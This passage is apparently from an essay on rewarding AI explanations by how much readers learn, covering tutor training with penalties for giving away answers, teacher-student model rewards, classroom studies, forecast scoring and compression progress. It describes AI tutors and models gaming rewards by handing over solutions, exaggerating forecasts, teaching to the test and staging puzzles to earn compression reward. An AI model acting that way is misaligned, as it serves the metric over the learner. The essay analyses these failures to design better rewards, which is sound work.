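The judges were language models that objected when the tutor gave away the answer or was otherwise unhelpful. Suppose students answer correctly 95% of the time when the tutor tells them the answer and 60% of the time when it gives hints. With a λ of 0.25, telling earns a reward of 0.70 and hinting earns 0.60, so the tutor learns to tell. With a λ of 0.75, telling earns only 0.20, so the tutor learns to hint.

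| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without the penalty, the tutor got the best results by giving away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. With a low penalty, tutors still used shortcuts, such as reducing the problem to "2+3=?".

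The trouble comes from the test, in which the student attempts the same problem with the whole conversation still available, so copying counts as success. Testing the student on a new problem of the same type, without the conversation, would remove most of the benefit of copying. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues accept that a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned would measure learning more accurately, and that nobody has tried their tutor with real students.

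*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from later experiments. It calls learning gain the right objective for a tutor but insufficient by itself, and finds that how a developer measures learning determines whether the reward favours teaching or telling. Its reward also gave the tutor no reason to encourage students. *PEARL* (2026) rewards emotional support, along with guiding questions and accuracy. However, a judge model scores these qualities from the conversation, so the reward measures how the tutor teaches rather than how much the student learns.

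### A second model as the reader

If human readers cost too much, another language model can read the explanation. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, did this to produce better training material for other models. Their teacher model sees a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation that connects them. A student model reads the problem and the explanation, and the reward is

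reward = understanding − λ × leaps

*Understanding* is the average log probability that the student then gives to the words of the correct solution, plus a weighted term for the least likely word, so that the average doesn't mask a single confusing step. A teacher rewarded only for this could score very well by repeating the solution. *Leaps* measures how differently the teacher, which has seen the solution, and the student, which hasn't, would predict each word of the explanation. An answer given without the steps leading to it is easy for the teacher to predict but hard for the student, so it lowers the reward.

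To check whether the reward tracked learning, Cetin and colleagues had a teacher model write 16 explanations of each problem and ranked them by reward. They then trained 16 student models, one on the explanations at each rank. The students' results on difficult maths and science tests correlated with the rank of their explanations at more than 0.89. The tests used new problems, so the results are better evidence of learning than a second attempt at the same problem would be.

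After reinforcement learning, the small teacher's explanations raised a student's average score from 39.2% to 49.5%, while edited explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.6%. Low-scoring explanations tended to rely on a calculator or include jokes.

People may well learn from the calculator, and some would like the jokes. An explanation that works for a model should work for a person if both lack the same knowledge and get stuck in the same places. A capable model already knows why the sky is blue, so it gains nothing from having it explained. A weaker model may not know, but it will read to the end however dull the text is. A person may stop a fifth of the way through.

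Developers can have a model play a student, but *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that simulated students still lack the spontaneous mistakes, changing emotions and long-term memory of real ones. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers have to specify what the simulated student knows and how that knowledge changes. *StudentSim* (2026) trains its simulator on records of real learners instead of relying only on instructions to act like one. Experts thought the resulting tutor was more accurate and gave better guidance, but this is again an opinion about the teaching, not a measure of learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) adds that a simulator that is valid for one purpose may not be valid for another.

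A direct check would be to rank a few hundred explanations by how much people gain from them, rank them again by how much the model gains, and compare the two rankings. The developer should repeat this with explanations written after training, in case training has exploited the model's quirks. The rankings will probably agree most on missing logical steps and least on anything that depends on patience or memory.

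### Practice with help and a test without it

Real students also show why a reward for immediate success is risky. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised experiment at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part, over four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to students who practised without AI:

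| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% worse |
| The version that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

A developer who rewarded correct answers during practice would rank both chatbots above ordinary study, with the one that gave hints far ahead. On the test, students who had used that chatbot did no better than those who had studied the ordinary way, and students who had used plain ChatGPT did worse. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, so asking them would not have corrected the developer's mistake.

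More recent evidence is mixed. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review, found strong evidence of cause and effect in 52 of the 1,686 papers it collected (covered in Schwartz, 2026, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Education Week). Students generally learned more when AI helped them understand material than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

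Several of the studies found a better experience without more learning. Student teachers who analysed physics data with a chatbot enjoyed it more than those who used Excel, but their learning gains did not differ significantly. Programmers did better while using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but not when they repeated the tasks without it about a week later. But in another study, 211 American undergraduates learned more about an unfamiliar technical subject with AI than with traditional resources, and were still ahead a week later. No study in the review shows whether gains last much longer than a week.

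The review also raises a problem for tutors trained to withhold answers. In an experiment with 199 American college students, one group got the correct answer and an explanation immediately after each attempt. The other group got encouragement and hints first. The group that got immediate answers did better on the later test, although the hints made students feel more encouraged and independent. A penalty for giving away the answer would have trained a tutor to avoid the method that worked better.

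Walker and colleagues point out that the successful hints in Turkey used guidance from teachers, while the hints in this experiment came from the AI. That may explain the difference. In any case, developers don't need a fixed rule against giving answers if they can test what students do later without help.

Such tests need many students. In one of the studies, 770 Taiwanese high school students took a five-month programming course, and those whose practice problems adapted to their behaviour scored 0.15 standard deviations higher when tested without help. By the formula above, reliably detecting an effect of that size takes about 700 students per group, although accounting for their earlier scores can reduce the number.

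Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, is more optimistic after reading 75 studies, of which 49 were broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Nine of the 14 preregistered studies were positive, almost the same share, which Deming takes as a sign that unpublished failures aren't a serious problem. With so few preregistered studies, however, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 87%. An audit described in Barshay (2026), *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, also found serious flaws in studies that pool the evidence on AI in education.

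### Forecasts, decisions and persuasion

Quizzes need questions with known answers. Forecasts can cover questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a law will pass. The usual measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast p and the outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The reward for an explanation is how much it reduces the reader's error:

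reward = (p before − o)² − (p after − o)²

Squaring matters because it discourages exaggeration. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and the evidence supports 70%. The table compares the expected reward with what the model would get if the developer used the plain distance between forecast and outcome:

| Reader's belief afterwards | Expected reward, squared error | Expected reward, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
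| 70% | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| 90% | 0 | +0.16 |
| 100% | −0.05 | +0.20 |

With plain distance, the model does best by making the reader certain. With squared error, it does best by leaving the reader at 70%.

However, the formula rewards a correct belief regardless of the output that produced it. Suppose the correct probability is 70%, and cautious readers who start at 50% move only halfway towards the model's forecast. The model then has to give a forecast of 90% to bring them to 70%. Training would therefore favour exaggeration, and a reader who trusted the model completely would end up at 90%. The model also gets the same reward whether a reader understands the reasons for a good forecast or simply copies it.

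Some outcomes depend on the reader. A student who comes to believe they will fail a course may stop working and fail, which makes their forecast accurate. Developers should use only events that readers can't affect.

Luck makes forecasts a slow signal too. In the example, the reward is +0.16 if the event happens and −0.24 if it doesn't. Showing that the average is above zero takes about 165 separate events. Recruiting a thousand readers for the same event wouldn't help much, because they would all be scored on the same outcome.

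Decision rewards have a similar weakness, because a model can earn them by telling people which option to choose. That is fine for someone choosing a train but less useful for someone learning to compare mortgages. Having the learner make a later decision without help would show whether they can compare mortgages themselves.

### What tests leave out

A test measures only what its writer thought to ask about. Someone who finishes the sky explanation wondering why the sky isn't violet may have gained something valuable, even if they answer no more test questions correctly. A history book can change how a reader understands the news for years without teaching them a fact they could repeat in an exam.

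This problem is worse when the value of reading something takes years to appear. Charles Darwin read Thomas Malthus's essay on population in 1838, for amusement by his own account, and found in it the struggle for existence that he needed for his theory of natural selection. He published *On the Origin of Species* 21 years later. A quiz on Malthus's argument would not have measured the essay's value to Darwin's work, and even the slowest of the delayed ratings would have been collected too early to reflect it.

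The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a measure of interest that needs no test questions. In his theory, an observer stores past experience as compactly as possible, and an idea is interesting when it makes that experience easier to compress:

compression progress = bits needed before − bits needed after

Both terms cover the same experience, and the "after" term includes the bits needed to store the new idea. Suppose someone remembers the colours of 100 skies at 3 bits each, or 300 bits in total. An explanation of scattering lets them predict most of the colours from the height of the sun. They now need only 1 bit per sky for the exceptions and 50 bits for the idea, so the total falls to 150 bits and the progress is 150 bits. Hearing the explanation again produces no further progress, and neither does reading a page of random numbers, because nobody can compress them.

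This captures part of what a quiz misses, because a new perspective can simplify memories that no examiner would ask about. By this measure, Malthus's essay was very valuable to Darwin because it organised observations that already filled his notebooks. But the formula covers only past experience, so an idea gets no credit yet for the future discoveries it will help explain.

Nobody can count the bits in a person's memory, but a developer could measure compression progress in a language model by checking how well it predicts a fixed collection of writing before and after it learns from an explanation. The choice of collection would determine which ideas count as valuable. If the collection were celebrity news, speculation about an actor's divorce might score higher than the theory of scattering.

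Compression progress is also easy to exploit as a training target. A model could show the reader 1,000 random-looking digits and then reveal that they are the digits of the square root of 2. Storing the digits takes about 3,300 bits and storing the rule takes very few, so this trick earns over 20 times as much reward as the sky explanation. It works like a teaser, because the model creates the puzzle that it then solves. The developer could reward only the compression of experience from outside the conversation, but a neat conspiracy theory might still earn a high reward by tying together everything a reader has read.

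### Teaching to the test, and testing users

A model that can guess the quiz questions will learn to answer them in its explanations. If quizzes often test the name of an effect, an explanation that repeats "Rayleigh scattering" three times may get a higher reward than one that makes the mechanism clear. The model may also leave out facts that quizzes rarely cover, such as an uncommon side effect of a medicine.

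Developers can make it harder for a model to teach to the test by choosing the questions after it has written the explanation, and by asking about situations the explanation doesn't mention. Over many rounds of training, the model will still learn the habits of the people who write the questions. A useful warning sign is a growing gap between readers' gains on the usual questions and their gains on new ones from outside writers. Schools face the same problem, but a model can try millions of explanations, far more than a teacher preparing a pupil for one exam.

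Paid readers can take all these tests, but they often have no interest in the subject and may give up sooner, or persist longer, than someone who asked the question. Testing real users avoids this but creates a privacy problem. For example, a quiz after an answer about HIV treatment would reveal much more than a thumbs-up, since it would record who misunderstands the treatment and suggest who is taking it.

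The app can protect users by changing some of the results at random before they leave the phone. If it reverses a quarter of the marks, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, no single mark is reliable evidence about anyone, but the developer can still estimate the averages. The added noise means the developer needs more readers. In the sky example, the number needed for each explanation would rise from about 250 to about 1,200.

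Tests also take users' time, often more than reading the answer did. Few people who ask when the last train leaves will want to take a quiz, so developers would have to rely on volunteers. Volunteers are probably keener to learn than other users, and an explanation that works for them may not work as well for others.
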